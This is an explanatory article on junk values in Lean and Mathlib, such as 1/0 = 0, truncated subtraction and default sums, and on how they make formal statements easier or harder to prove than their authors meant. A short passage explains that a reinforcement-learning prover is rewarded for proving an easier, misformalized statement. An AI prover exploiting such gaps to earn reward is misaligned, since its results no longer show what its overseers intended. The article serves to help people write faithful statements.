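# Junk values in Lean and Mathlib: how total functions let formal statements be proved more easily than intended

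## Why does Lean say that 1/0 = 0?

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs, together with a program that checks the proofs. Lean's users maintain a library called Mathlib, which supplies the definitions most of them use, such as those of numbers, functions, integrals and groups. Mathlib defines division for any two real numbers, even when the second is 0, and 1/0 equals 0. Likewise, 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers, and an integral that diverges equals 0. A *junk value* is the value a library assigns to an operation on inputs where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined.

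Newcomers tend to take the convention for a mistake. In March 2020, Stanescu (2020) asked other Lean users whether there was a typo in a Mathlib theorem about hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal ones. The theorem gives the "standard part" of an infinite hyperreal as 0, while textbooks leave it undefined. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asked Stanescu in reply whether he knew that 1/0 = 0 in Lean. That July, Buzzard published "Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ" on the Xena blog, and it has been the standard explanation since. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, and Wayne, in *1/0 = 0*, both refer readers to it. Buzzard explains that Mathlib's division and the mathematician's division are different functions, and that mathematicians do not notice the difference because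 in practice they never divide by 0.

### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Every expression in Lean has a type, which fixes what kind of thing the expression stands for. The numeral 3 can have the type ℕ of natural numbers or the type ℝ of real numbers. A function that takes one real number and returns another has the type ℝ → ℝ. Statements fit into the same scheme: 2 = 2 is itself a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type, so that proving a theorem means constructing an object of the right type. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for programmers, has about the smallest possible example:

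```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl
```

The theorem's name comes first. The *formal statement*, which is the theorem as written in Lean, is between the colon and `:=`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, here the single command `rfl`, which proves any goal of the form "this thing equals itself".

Real proofs run to hundreds of lines and use commands that search for useful theorems or simplify expressions. Every proof, however it was produced, goes to the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement. In *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) contrast the kernel, which traces every accepted proof back to the axioms, with a large language model, whose arguments can be plausible but unreliable. The kernel has no access to what the author of a statement meant, so if someone writes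 a slightly different theorem from the one they intended, it checks the proof of the theorem they wrote.

The kernel's verdict is also useful for training AI systems. A *prover*, an AI system that writes formal proofs, can learn by reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In Lean, the reward can be 1 for a proof that the kernel accepts and 0 for anything else, so no human has to read the proofs, and a persuasive but wrong argument gets 0. However, the reward depends only on whether the prover proves the formal statement. If that statement is easier to prove than the theorem its author meant, a proof of the easier statement still gets a reward of 1.

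### Why division returns a number for every input

Functions in Lean are *total*, meaning that they return a value on every input of their type. Division of real numbers takes any two real numbers, including 0 as the divisor, and returns a real number. So 1/0 is a legitimate expression of type ℝ and has to equal some real number. In Haskell and many other programming languages, division by zero stops the program with an error. Inoue (2025), in *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, summarizes Buzzard's article as arguing that it is better for Lean functions always to return a value because they appear in proofs as well as in programs.

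Wayne lists the main ways a system can handle 1/0. It can forbid the expression, as Agda and Idris do, return an object that is not a real number, or return a real number. The proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now Rocq) return a real number. Earlier versions of Lean required a proof with each division that the denominator is not 0, but according to Meiburg and colleagues this caused technical trouble when users rewrote expressions.

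Once the library has to pick a number, 0 is the convenient one. Voss (2023), in *Opaque junk values for partial functions*, proposed hiding the default values from users, so that nobody could prove oddities such as 1 − 2 = 3 − 6 in the natural numbers. Several of Lean's regular contributors replied that they wanted the values in plain view because they use them. Buzzard's canonical example was the law

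(a + b)/c = a/c + b/c.

Textbooks state the law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c for c ≠ 0. In Mathlib it holds for every c, because at c = 0 the left side is 0 and the right side is 0 + 0. No other default value would work. If x/0 were some fixed number d, the law at c = 0 would become d = d + d, which is true only when d = 0. Because the law has no condition on c, a person or an automatic simplifier can apply it without first proving that c ≠ 0.

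Lean inherited the convention from older systems. Paulson, who created Isabelle, told its users that the convention is a convenience with no deep reason behind it. His example was (ab)/(cd) = (a/c)(b/d), which also no longer needs the condition that c and d are nonzero, and he traced the technique back at least to the Boyer–Moore prover of the 1970s. In *Adventures in Formalization 4*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Rob gave a more technical reason for the same choice in Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and HOL Light. Those systems rely heavily on decision procedures, algorithms that settle every statement of a certain kind, and setting the inverse of 0 to 0 is the easiest way to keep such an algorithm for statements about real numbers that contain division.

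Integrals show the same economy. The change-of-variables formula says that for a differentiable map f that sends no two points of a set s to the same place,

∫ over f(s) of g(y) dy = ∫ over s of |det f′(x)| · g(f(x)) dx,

where the determinant accounts for how much f stretches space near x. Textbooks normally ask that g be integrable, which means that the integral of |g| is finite. Mathlib's version asks nothing of g, as Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out in the discussion with Voss. Take f(x) = 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, and g(y) = 1/y. The left side is the integral of 1/y from 0 to 2, which is infinite. The right side is the integral of 2 · 1/(2x), that is of 1/x, from 0 to 1, which is infinite too. Mathlib gives both the value 0, and the equation holds.

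A reader may still worry that one side could be 0 by default while the other is a genuine integral that happens to equal 0. Boldt (2025) raised this worry in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, and complained that he could not translate the Lean theorem back into mathematics. Gouëzel agreed that the formula alone does not settle the matter. A companion theorem, just before it in Mathlib, rules out the mismatch by showing that g is integrable on f(s) if and only if the function on the right-hand side is integrable on s. Either both sides are genuine integrals or both are 0 by default. A user who wants the textbook theorem needs both results, but looking up the formula does not bring up the companion theorem.

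In the same discussion with Voss, Reid Barton disputed that the convention saves work overall. He argued that users nearly always need the facts that make an expression well-defined anyway, so a library might as well collect them at the point of division, where automation could reuse them later. He thought the prevailing view in Mathlib was wrong but did not expect it to change. Most of the others who replied disagreed, based on their experience. Johan Commelin conceded that a default value can occasionally cause a user problems, but said it spares everyone a great many side conditions.

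### Why no contradiction follows

Lean can define 1/0 as 0 without creating a contradiction, even though schoolchildren learn that dividing by zero lets one prove 1 = 2. Let div(a, b) be the ordinary quotient of a by b when b ≠ 0, and let div(a, 0) be 0. Lean's `/` is this function, and defining it assumes nothing new about numbers. If someone derived a contradiction using div, one could replace each occurrence of div with its definition and obtain a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. Lean's division agrees with ordinary division when b ≠ 0, and the two can't conflict when b = 0 because ordinary division is undefined there.

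The familiar bad proofs must then break somewhere, and it helps to see where. A typical one runs:

1. By convention, 1/0 = 0.
2. Multiply both sides by 0. This gives 0 · (1/0) = 0.
3. But b · (a/b) = a, so with a = 1 and b = 0 we have 0 · (1/0) = 1.
4. Hence 1 = 0.

The mistake is in step 3. In Lean, as in a textbook, the law b · (a/b) = a requires b ≠ 0, because its proof multiplies b by the inverse of b, and 0 has no inverse, since no number multiplied by 0 gives 1. Using step 3 in Lean would therefore require a proof that 0 ≠ 0. Wayne finds the same mistake in nearly every refutation that readers sent him. They assume that giving 1/0 a value also gives 0 an inverse, which it does not.

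So each law about division has to earn its place separately. Wayne works through two. The law a · (b/c) = b · (a/c) loses its condition, since both sides are 0 when c is 0. The law a/a = 1 keeps its condition, since 0/0 is 0. Lean's own library states the second, for natural numbers, as follows:

```
theorem Nat.div_self {n : Nat} (H : 0 < n) : n / n = 1
```

Here `H` is a *guard*, a hypothesis that keeps an operation inside its ordinary domain. Anyone using this theorem to simplify n/n must first prove that n is positive.

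A cleverer objection that Wayne received comes from calculus. The limit of sin(x)/x as x approaches 0 is 1, but the convention makes sin(0)/0 equal 0, which supposedly gives 1 = 0. That conclusion assumes that a function's limit at a point equals its value there, which is true only if the function is continuous at that point. With the convention, sin(x)/x is discontinuous at 0, because its value there is 0 while its limit is still 1.

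### Soundness and faithfulness

A system is *sound* if no false formal statement is provable in it, and a formal statement is *faithful* if it means what its author intended. Junk values do not affect soundness, but they put faithfulness at risk. Bhavik Mehta made this distinction when Boldt asked whether a division by zero could go unnoticed deep inside a complicated proof. Mehta replied that this would not make Lean accept an incorrect proof, but that Lean may accept a correct proof of a dubious statement.

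Voss gives the example of a dubious statement that for every natural number n there is a k such that n/k = k. On the ordinary reading, where k cannot be 0, the claim is false. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so for n = 2 the quotient is 2 when k = 1, 1 when k = 2, and 0 for every larger k, and it never equals k. But the claim is true in Lean, with a one-line proof that takes k = 0. The proof is valid because the formal statement allows k to be 0 and Lean defines n/0 as 0. Whoever wrote the statement made a mistake if they meant k to be nonzero. A formal statement that does not say what the informal claim says is a *misformalization*, and the kernel cannot detect one.

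Junk values can also mislead a mathematician reading Lean. Boldt observed that on seeing a/b = 0 he would conclude that a = 0, without considering that b might be 0. A more serious case involves the Riemann zeta function ζ, which is undefined at 1 but which Mathlib's definition gives the value ½(γ − log 4π) there, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. The Riemann hypothesis says that all zeros of ζ other than the negative even integers have real part ½. James Hanson pointed out in reply to Boldt that if the junk value at 1 had been 0, a natural-looking formal version of the hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real problem. Mathlib's statement includes the guard s ≠ 1, which is not strictly necessary given the actual junk value but saves the reader from having to know that.

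How far does the danger reach? Meiburg and colleagues answer with Fermat's Last Theorem, in the form used by Buzzard's project to formalize it:

```
theorem PNat.pow_add_pow_ne_pow
  (x y z : ℕ+) (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) : x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Here ℕ+ is the type of positive integers. The statement uses addition, powers and inequality, none of which has a junk value on these inputs. Its proof is full of division and other operations that do have junk values, but junk values can change a theorem's meaning only through the operations in its statement. If a lemma in the proof relied on 1/0 = 0, it would still be a true statement about the function div, and anything that followed from it would also be true. The final statement contains no division, so it would still mean what Fermat meant.

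When Meiburg and colleagues wrote, a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was hypothetical. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announced one, which its model Claude wrote in eleven days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, the people involved wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, and a separate program confirmed that this statement matched Mathlib's. To judge whether the statement is faithful, a reader needs to check only that line and the definitions behind it, not the rest of the proof. The proof's soundness, however, depends on the checker's code. Within days, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean, since patched, let a very short invalid proof of the same theorem through.

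The definitions behind a statement need as much scrutiny as the statement itself. Meiburg and colleagues' theorem about telling quantum states apart uses relative entropy, a measure D(ρ‖σ) of how distinguishable a state ρ is from a state σ. Under the textbook definition, D is infinite for some pairs of states. Mathlib's usual convention would have been to assign those pairs the value 0, which is also the value for two identical states. The theorem takes a minimum of D over a set of states σ, so a single σ for which D(ρ‖σ) should be infinite would have made the minimum 0 and changed the result. They instead chose a number type that includes ∞. This made the proofs longer, since ∞ − ∞ has no sensible value and terms no longer cancel freely. The extra work revealed a gap in the published proof they were following, which had subtracted two relative entropies as if both were sure to be finite.

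## Which values does Mathlib return outside an operation's domain?

Meiburg and colleagues avoided a wrong minimum because they knew which value Mathlib's usual convention would have substituted for an infinite relative entropy. Junk values are often 0, but not always, and the notation doesn't show them. When Voss (2025), in *Documenting lean pitfalls*, asked other users to comment on a guide to Lean's traps, Meiburg replied that someone should maintain an index of junk values. By the next day he had proposed a test file for Mathlib that would record many of them. Voss's guide is now on the Lean community's website, but he intended its list of functions that return junk values as examples and described it as far from complete.

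Lean cannot generate the index by itself, because someone who knows the ordinary mathematics has to decide which values count as junk. While writing a tool to simplify trigonometric expressions, Darylgolden (2026, *Norm num and junk values*) found that `norm_num`, a Mathlib command that evaluates numerical expressions, made simplifications that depended on 0/0 = 0, and asked whether Lean could detect when a step used such a convention. Riccardo Brasca answered that for Lean these are just values, and that "junk" is a human notion.

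The table sorts the common cases into four kinds. A *default* is a value that Mathlib supplies where the operation has no ordinary value. *Truncation or rounding* changes a result so that it fits the type. *Clamping* moves the input to the nearest point of the domain and applies the operation there. *Changed by type* means that familiar symbols have a different meaning because of the type of the numbers. In the table, a % b is the remainder when a is divided by b, ℤ is the type of integers, and `Fin n` is the type of natural numbers less than n. The lemmas come from Lean's own library or from Mathlib.

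| Kind | Operation | Input | Value | Lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Division in a field | a / 0 | 0 | `div_zero` |
| Default | Inverse in a field | 0⁻¹ | 0 | `inv_zero` |
| Default | Division in ℕ or ℤ | a / 0 | 0 | `Nat.div_zero`, `Int.ediv_zero` |
| Default | Remainder in ℕ or ℤ | a % 0 | a | `Nat.mod_zero`, `Int.emod_zero` |
| Default | `Real.log` | 0 | 0 | `Real.log_zero` |
| Default | `Real.log` | −x, for x > 0 | log x | `Real.log_neg_eq_log` |
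| Default | `deriv` | f not differentiable at x | 0 | `deriv_zero_of_not_differentiableAt` |
| Default | Integral | function not integrable | 0 | `MeasureTheory.integral_undef` |
| Default | Infinite sum | terms not summable | 0 | `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable` |
| Default | Infinite product | product does not converge | 1 | `tprod_eq_one_of_not_multipliable` |
| Default | Supremum in ℝ | empty set | 0 | `Real.sSup_empty` |
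| Default | Supremum in ℝ | set with no upper bound | 0 | `Real.sSup_of_not_bddAbove` |
| Default | `Nat.card` | infinite type | 0 | `Nat.card_eq_zero_of_infinite` |
| Default | `Set.ncard` | infinite set | 0 | `Set.Infinite.ncard` |
| Default | `Module.finrank` | infinite-dimensional vector space | 0 | `Module.finrank_of_not_finite` |
| Default | `Nat.divisors` | 0 | empty set | `Nat.divisors_zero` |
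| Default | `List.getD` | position past the end of the list | the default that the user supplied | `List.getD_eq_default` |
| Default | `riemannZeta` | 1 | (γ − log 4π)/2 | `riemannZeta_one` |
| Truncation or rounding | Subtraction in ℕ | a − b, for a ≤ b | 0 | `Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le` |
| Truncation or rounding | Division in ℕ | 7 / 2 | 3 | `Nat.floor_div_eq_div` |
| Truncation or rounding | Division in ℤ | −7 / 2 | −4 | `Int.emod_nonneg` |
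| Clamping | `Int.toNat` | z ≤ 0 | 0 | `Int.toNat_of_nonpos` |
| Clamping | `Real.sqrt` | x ≤ 0 | 0 | `Real.sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos` |
| Clamping | `Real.arcsin` | x ≥ 1 | π/2 | `Real.arcsin_of_one_le` |
| Clamping | `Real.arcsin` | x ≤ −1 | −π/2 | `Real.arcsin_of_le_neg_one` |
| Changed by type | 1 / 2 | read in ℕ | 0 | `Nat.div_eq_of_lt` |
| Changed by type | 2 − 3 | read in ℕ+ | 1 | `PNat.sub_coe` |
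| Changed by type | 2 + 2 | read in `Fin 3` | 1 | `Fin.val_add` |

Only values that replace an undefined result are junk values in the strict sense. These include the defaults, and the values from clamping when the input is outside the domain. For example, √(−4) and arcsin 2 do not exist as real numbers, and no natural number equals −3. Truncated subtraction on the natural numbers also produces junk values, because it returns 0 when the true difference is negative, as in 2 − 3. Rounded division does not, because dividing 7 by 2 to get 3 with remainder 1 is an ordinary operation taught in school, which Lean writes with the same sign as exact division. Nor is 2 + 2 = 1 junk in `Fin 3`, where addition wraps around as on a clock. These cases can mislead a reader just as badly, so a check limited to strict junk values would miss many faulty statements.

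### Defaults

Some defaults are safer to rely on than others. Mathlib's definition of a field requires 0⁻¹ = 0, so this holds for every field in the library. Most other defaults depend on how someone happened to write a definition. In *guaranteed junk value*, Buzzard (2024) described a power series that his textbook summed from n = 1, because its terms involved the divisors of n and every positive integer divides 0. He found it easier in Lean to start at n = 0. Mathlib's `Nat.divisors` has to return a finite set, and it returns the empty set for 0, so the extra term was 0 and the sum didn't change. Buzzard wondered whether he could rely on this value, since he recalled that Mathlib's square root of −1 had changed at least once.

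Contributors disagree about how much users should rely on the exact values. In the discussion of Voss's guide, Julian Berman suggested leaving the values out, or at least warning readers not to depend on them. Voss replied that Mathlib's own lemmas depend on them freely. Buzzard, who had once written that 0/0 might as well be 37, said in the same discussion that he had known this was not quite accurate, because some junk values are better than others, but kept the line to stress that there only has to be some value.

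The default value for the remainder, like that for division, lets a law hold without conditions. For natural numbers, Mathlib has the identity b · (a/b) + a % b = a for every b. When b = 0, the first term is 0, so a % 0 must be a. An infinite product that does not converge gets the value 1, the neutral element for multiplication, as 0 is for addition.

When the default is 0, it is often also the correct value for another input. `Nat.card`, which counts the elements of a type, returns 0 for both the empty type and ℕ. `Module.finrank`, which gives the dimension of a vector space, returns 0 for both the trivial space and ℝ as a vector space over ℚ, which is infinite-dimensional. Proving that `Module.finrank` returns 0 therefore does not by itself prove that the space is trivial.

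Mathlib's infinite sums also have an unexpected domain, because the default notion of convergence ignores the order of the terms. A series of real numbers converges in this sense exactly when the sum of its absolute values is finite. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … fails this test, so Mathlib's default infinite sum returns 0, although the usual sum is log 2.

Suprema cause more trouble than any other operation in the table. LeanSearch, a search site for Mathlib, shows that Mathlib defines the supremum of a set of real numbers as its least upper bound if the set is non-empty and has an upper bound, and as 0 otherwise. Voss's guide mentioned only unbounded sets until Weiyi Wang pointed out that the empty set also gets 0. Adding an element to a set can therefore lower its supremum. For example, adding −5 to the empty set lowers the supremum from 0 to −5.

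The empty set can also enter a calculation unnoticed. Joseph Myers warned Voss about the notation for a supremum or infimum restricted by a condition, and Floris van Doorn supplied an example:

```
⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x
```

A mathematician reads `⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x` as the supremum of all real numbers below −3, which is −3. In Lean it is 0, because the notation stands for two nested suprema. The outer one runs over every real x, and for each x, the inner one runs over the proofs that x < −3. If x is 10, there are no such proofs, so the inner supremum is over an empty set and returns 0. The outer supremum is therefore taken over the numbers below −3 together with 0, and the largest of these is 0. The set form, `sSup {x : ℝ | x < -3}`, gives −3.

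For lists, the result depends on which lookup the user chooses. If position `i` is past the end of list `l`, `List.getD` returns a value the user supplied, `l[i]!` returns the element type's default, which is 0 for natural numbers, and `l[i]?` returns `none`. Plain `l[i]` requires a proof that the position exists.

### Truncation, rounding and clamping

For integers a and b with b ≠ 0, Lean rounds the quotient a/b so that the remainder is never negative. Dividing −7 by 2 gives −4, 7 by −2 gives −3, and −7 by −2 gives 4, each with remainder 1. For example, 2 · (−4) + 1 = −7. The exact quotients are −3.5, −3.5 and 3.5, so Lean rounds down when the divisor is positive and up when it is negative. Some of these results differ from those in C, which rounds toward zero and gives −3, −3 and 3, and in Python, which always rounds down and gives −4, −4 and 3.

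Mathlib clamps the input of the arcsine, whose domain runs from −1 to 1. It treats an input above 1 as 1 and an input below −1 as −1. The resulting function never decreases and has no jumps, whereas returning 0 outside the domain would cause both jumps and decreases. Mathlib also clamps the input of the square root, replacing a negative number with 0 before taking the root. Imperial College's course notes, *An introduction to the real numbers*, introduce `real.sqrt` as a function from all of ℝ to ℝ and follow it with the heading "Garbage in, garbage out".

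### When the type changes the operation

Lean decides what `/` and `-` mean from the types of their operands, and it treats a numeral as a natural number when nothing else settles its type. `1/2` with no type specified is therefore 0. In *further reading about why `a/0 = 0` and `a \in ℕ, a=4/3`*, a beginner posting as rzeta0 (2024) was surprised that Lean accepts `a = 4/3` for a natural number `a`. Lean accepts it because `4/3` is 1 in the natural numbers.

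This often goes wrong in exponents. When x is a real number, its type does not determine the type of the exponent in `x ^ (1/2)`. Lean treats 1/2 as a natural number, which is 0, so the expression equals x⁰, or 1. To get the square root, the author has to write `x ^ (1/2 : ℝ)`.

Conversions between types have a similar effect, and what matters is when they happen. Let a = 2 and b = 3 be natural numbers. If Lean subtracts first and then converts the result to an integer, the answer is 0. If it converts a and b first, the answer is −1. The formulas differ only in the placement of a type annotation:

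```
((a - b : ℕ) : ℤ)     -- 0
((a : ℤ) - (b : ℤ))   -- -1
```

The value of 2 − 3 depends on the type. In ℕ+, the positive integers, it is 1, the smallest value available. In `Fin 4` it is 3, because the result wraps around. Buzzard remarked in the discussion of Voss's guide that users regularly ask about 2 + 2 in `Fin 3`, and he had even proposed removing addition from these types. The difference ∞ − ∞, which complicated the proof about quantum states, is 0 in Mathlib's non-negative extended real numbers and −∞ in its full extended real numbers.

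### The Riemann zeta function at 1

Mathlib gives the zeta function a value of about −0.98 at 1. Nobody chose this value. It comes from a division by zero inside the definition, and one can calculate it by hand. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* notes only that the construction assigns some value at 1.

Mathlib builds ζ from a related function Λ, the completed zeta function. Write G(s) = π^(−s/2) · Γ(s/2), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Mathlib first constructs a function Λ₀ that is differentiable at every complex number, and then sets

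Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

ζ(s) = Λ(s)/G(s).

At s = 1 the last term of Λ is 1/0, which Mathlib evaluates as 0. Since Γ(1/2) = √π, G(1) is 1. Mathlib's ζ(1) is therefore Λ₀(1) − 1.

To find that number, take s close to 1 but different from it. Nothing is undefined there, and rearranging the two definitions gives

Λ₀(s) − 1/s = G(s) · ζ(s) − 1/(s − 1).

The left side is continuous at 1, where it equals Λ₀(1) − 1, so Mathlib's ζ(1) is the limit of the right side. With h = s − 1, the standard expansions near 1 are

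ζ(1 + h) = 1/h + γ + …

G(1 + h) = 1 − ½(γ + log 4π) · h + …

where the omitted terms vanish as h shrinks to 0 (in the second line, even after division by h). Their product is 1/h + γ − ½(γ + log 4π) plus terms that vanish. Subtracting 1/h leaves

ζ(1) = ½(γ − log 4π) ≈ ½(0.5772 − 2.5310) ≈ −0.977.

Mathlib proves this formula as `riemannZeta_one`, and it also appears in *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of formally verified oddities. In the discussion that Boldt started, Hanson says Mathlib needed the formula to show that ζ(1) ≠ 0. An older documentation page, *Asymptotics of ζ s as s → 1*, lists among its main results that ζ(1) ≠ 0 "with our definition" of ζ(1).

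The same definition also divides by zero at other points. At −2, −4, −6 and so on, the gamma function in G is undefined, so Mathlib gives it the value 0. The formula for ζ then divides by 0 and returns 0, which happens to be the true value of ζ at those points. At s = 0 the formula would also return 0, but the true value is −½, so Mathlib overrides the formula and sets ζ(0) to −½. The only point where ζ has no true value is s = 1.

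An equally natural definition of ζ would have given a different value at 1. Textbooks introduce ζ(s) as the sum of 1/nˢ over the positive integers n, which converges when the real part of s exceeds 1. At s = 1 the sum diverges, so Mathlib's infinite sum returns 0, while its ζ returns −0.977. Mathlib's theorem that equates the two therefore requires the real part of s to exceed 1. If Mathlib had used the sum to define ζ(1), the value would have been 0, and Hanson's warning about the Riemann hypothesis would have applied.

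### Errors in published lists

Values like these are easy to get wrong, and two recent lists of them, written for people and machines that work with Lean, contain mistakes. One is in an appendix to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of Lean benchmarks. The other is in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025). During the training of ByteDance's prover, a language model that judges whether proposed lemmas are provable receives this second list. Most entries in both lists are right, including those for division, truncated subtraction and square roots.

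Both lists give log x = 0 for every x ≤ 0. That is true at 0, but Mathlib's *Real logarithm* defines log x as log |x| for negative x, so log(−2) is log 2, or about 0.69. A lemma on the same page, `Real.log_eq_zero`, states that log x is 0 only when x is 0, 1 or −1. Someone who tested the lists' rule only at −1 would get 0 and might wrongly think the rule was correct. Mathlib's contributors were discussing a change to log |x| in April 2020, so the lists may use an older definition.

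The documentation gives two reasons for the current definition of the real logarithm. The law log(xy) = log x + log y holds for all nonzero x and y, and the derivative of log x is 1/x everywhere except at 0. The lemma `Real.deriv_log`, which states the second result with `deriv`, doesn't need that exception. The logarithm is not differentiable at 0, so `deriv` returns 0 there, and Mathlib also defines 1/0 as 0.

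The wrong entry can lead the judge to reject true lemmas and accept false ones. Mathlib contains a proof that log(xy) = log x + log y for all nonzero x and y, but a judge that applied the list to x = y = −2 would find log 4 on the left and 0 + 0 on the right, and would reject the lemma. It would also accept the false claim that log x = 0 for every negative x. The judge's instructions use the derivative of the logarithm as an example of a fact that is unprovable without a condition such as x ≠ 0. That is correct for a lemma stating that the logarithm *has* the derivative 1/x at x, which requires differentiability, but wrong for the equation about `deriv`.

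The remaining errors are smaller. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give arcsin x = 0 for |x| > 1, where Mathlib returns π/2 or −π/2. *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists `Nat.encard` as returning 0 for infinite sets, but Mathlib has no function of that name. The function that returns 0 is `Set.ncard`. `Set.encard` returns ∞ so that an infinite set does not get the same size as an empty one.

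## When does a junk value make a theorem easier, harder or merely different?

The effect of a junk value on a theorem depends on whether the operation occurs in a hypothesis or in the conclusion, and under "for all" or "there exists". In Lean, the convention that division by zero gives 0 makes it possible to prove that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, which is false in textbook mathematics. The same convention makes it impossible to prove that x/x = 1 for every real x, because 0/0 is 0.

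Lists of translation errors tend to sort them by cause. *FormalRx* (2026) classifies errors in *autoformalization*, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a formal language. One category covers truncation, with separate entries for division, subtraction and functions whose outputs have a discrete type. A reviewer can use these entries to decide where to look, but not to determine whether an error makes the theorem easier or harder to prove.

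Ammanamanchi and colleagues distinguish specification errors, which leave something out of the formal statement, from formalization errors, which translate something wrongly. They expect a specification error to make a problem easier. That is right when the missing part is something to prove, such as the second half of a two-part question. But when the missing part is a hypothesis, the theorem covers more cases and can only become harder. For example, one olympiad problem in their collection is to prove that the pairs formed from 997 distinct points in the plane have at least 1991 different midpoints. An early Lean version left out the condition that the 997 points are distinct, which made the statement false, because there is only one midpoint if all the points coincide.

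Dropping a hypothesis can also do no harm. In one textbook exercise in the audit, T is a linear map on a finite-dimensional space, and the goal is to show that there is a subspace that meets the null space of T only in 0 and on which T already takes all its values. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", but the null space has a complement in any vector space, and every complement has the required properties. The Lean version is therefore true and more general than the textbook's. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count the omission as a defect because they mistakenly think the result needs the condition.

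### The rule by position

A missing guard is a missing hypothesis, so its effect follows the same logic. The rule below is original analysis based on elementary logic, not a result from the literature. Let P(x) be a claim about x that uses an operation such as division, and let D be the set of inputs on which the operation has its ordinary meaning. Suppose the author means P(x) only for x in D but omits the guard x ∈ D. The formal statement then covers every x of the type.

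Suppose first that the conclusion is "for all x, P(x)". Without the guard it amounts to

(for all x in D, P(x)) and (for all x outside D, P(x)).

Without the guard, the statement combines the intended theorem with a claim about the cases the guard would have excluded, so the missing guard never makes the theorem easier. Sometimes the additional claim is true and takes no effort to prove, as in the law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which also holds at c = 0. If the theorem says that x/x = 1 for every real x, the additional claim is 0/0 = 1, which is false in Lean and makes the whole theorem false.

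Now suppose that the conclusion is "there exists x such that P(x)". Without the guard it amounts to

(some x in D satisfies P(x)) or (some x outside D satisfies P(x)).

This gives a prover a second way to succeed, so the theorem never becomes harder. The opening example has a proof of one line:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The angle brackets contain 0 as the chosen x and Mathlib's lemma `div_zero` as the proof that it works. Voss's claim that every natural number n has a k with n/k = k has the same weakness, since k = 0 works for every n.

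Claims about the value of an infinite sum, an integral, a limit or a derivative lose something else. When a textbook states that a series sums to less than 1, it also means that the series converges. In Lean the same inequality does not require convergence. The harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, yet this statement is provable:

```
example : (∑' n : ℕ, (1 : ℝ) / n) < 1
```

Here `∑'` is Mathlib's notation for an infinite sum. The proof needs only that the harmonic series diverges, that Mathlib therefore gives its sum as 0, and that 0 < 1. (The sum starts at n = 0, but that term is 1/0 and contributes nothing.)

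A claim about an infinite sum can hold without convergence only if Lean's default value, 0, satisfies the claim. For example, a proof that 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 also shows that the series converges, because Lean gives a divergent series the sum 0. Likewise, a proof that `deriv f x` equals 3 shows that f is differentiable at x, but a proof that it equals 0 does not, because `deriv` also returns 0 where the derivative doesn't exist, as with |x| at 0. Formal statements therefore need the most care when the claimed value is 0, or when the claim is an upper bound that 0 satisfies.

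All these effects reverse when the junk value is in a hypothesis, because a theorem of the form "if A, then C" becomes harder to prove as A assumes less. Take the claim that if the terms of a series are non-negative and sum to less than 1, then each term is less than 1. This is true in a textbook but false in Lean. If every term is 2, the series diverges, so its sum is 0 by default and the hypothesis holds, but no term is less than 1. Negation also reverses the effects. For example, "no real x satisfies 1/x = 0" is true in a textbook but false in Lean, where 1/0 = 0.

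| Where the operation occurs | What the junk value changes | The theorem becomes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, under "for all" | There are extra cases to prove | Harder or false, unless the extra cases are trivial | Every real x satisfies x/x = 1 |
| Conclusion, under "there exists" | There are extra candidates | Easier, if a candidate works | Some real x satisfies 1/x = 0 |
| Conclusion, as the value of a sum or limit | Convergence can drop out of the claim | Easier, if the default satisfies the claim | The harmonic series sums to less than 1 |
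| Hypothesis, under "for all" | The hypothesis assumes more | Easier, and possibly vacuous | `algebra_56552` |
| Hypothesis, under "there exists" | The hypothesis assumes less | Harder or false | If 1/x = c for some real x, then c ≠ 0 |
| Hypothesis, as the value of a sum or limit | The hypothesis can admit divergent cases | Harder or false | If non-negative terms sum to less than 1, each is less than 1 |

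The table covers inputs the author meant to exclude. Truncation and rounding are less predictable because they change results on inputs the author meant to include, and one usually has to calculate the effect. *FormalRx* warns that truncated subtraction is easy to overlook inside an absolute value. If Lean truncates the difference of natural numbers a and b, |a − b| is 0 whenever a is less than b. Truncation can make the distance too small but never too large, so an upper bound on |a − b| is easier to prove than the author intended, and a lower bound is harder. When the bound is a hypothesis, these effects on the theorem's difficulty are reversed.

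Some divisions by zero have no effect. The theorem about quantum states that Meiburg and colleagues formalized divides by the number n of copies of a state, and n can be 0. But the theorem concerns the limit as n grows, and a limit does not depend on any finite number of terms. Their formal statement also asserts that both sequences converge to the same number, so they have to prove convergence, whereas in an equation between two limits either side could be a default value.

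### A hypothesis that no sequence satisfies

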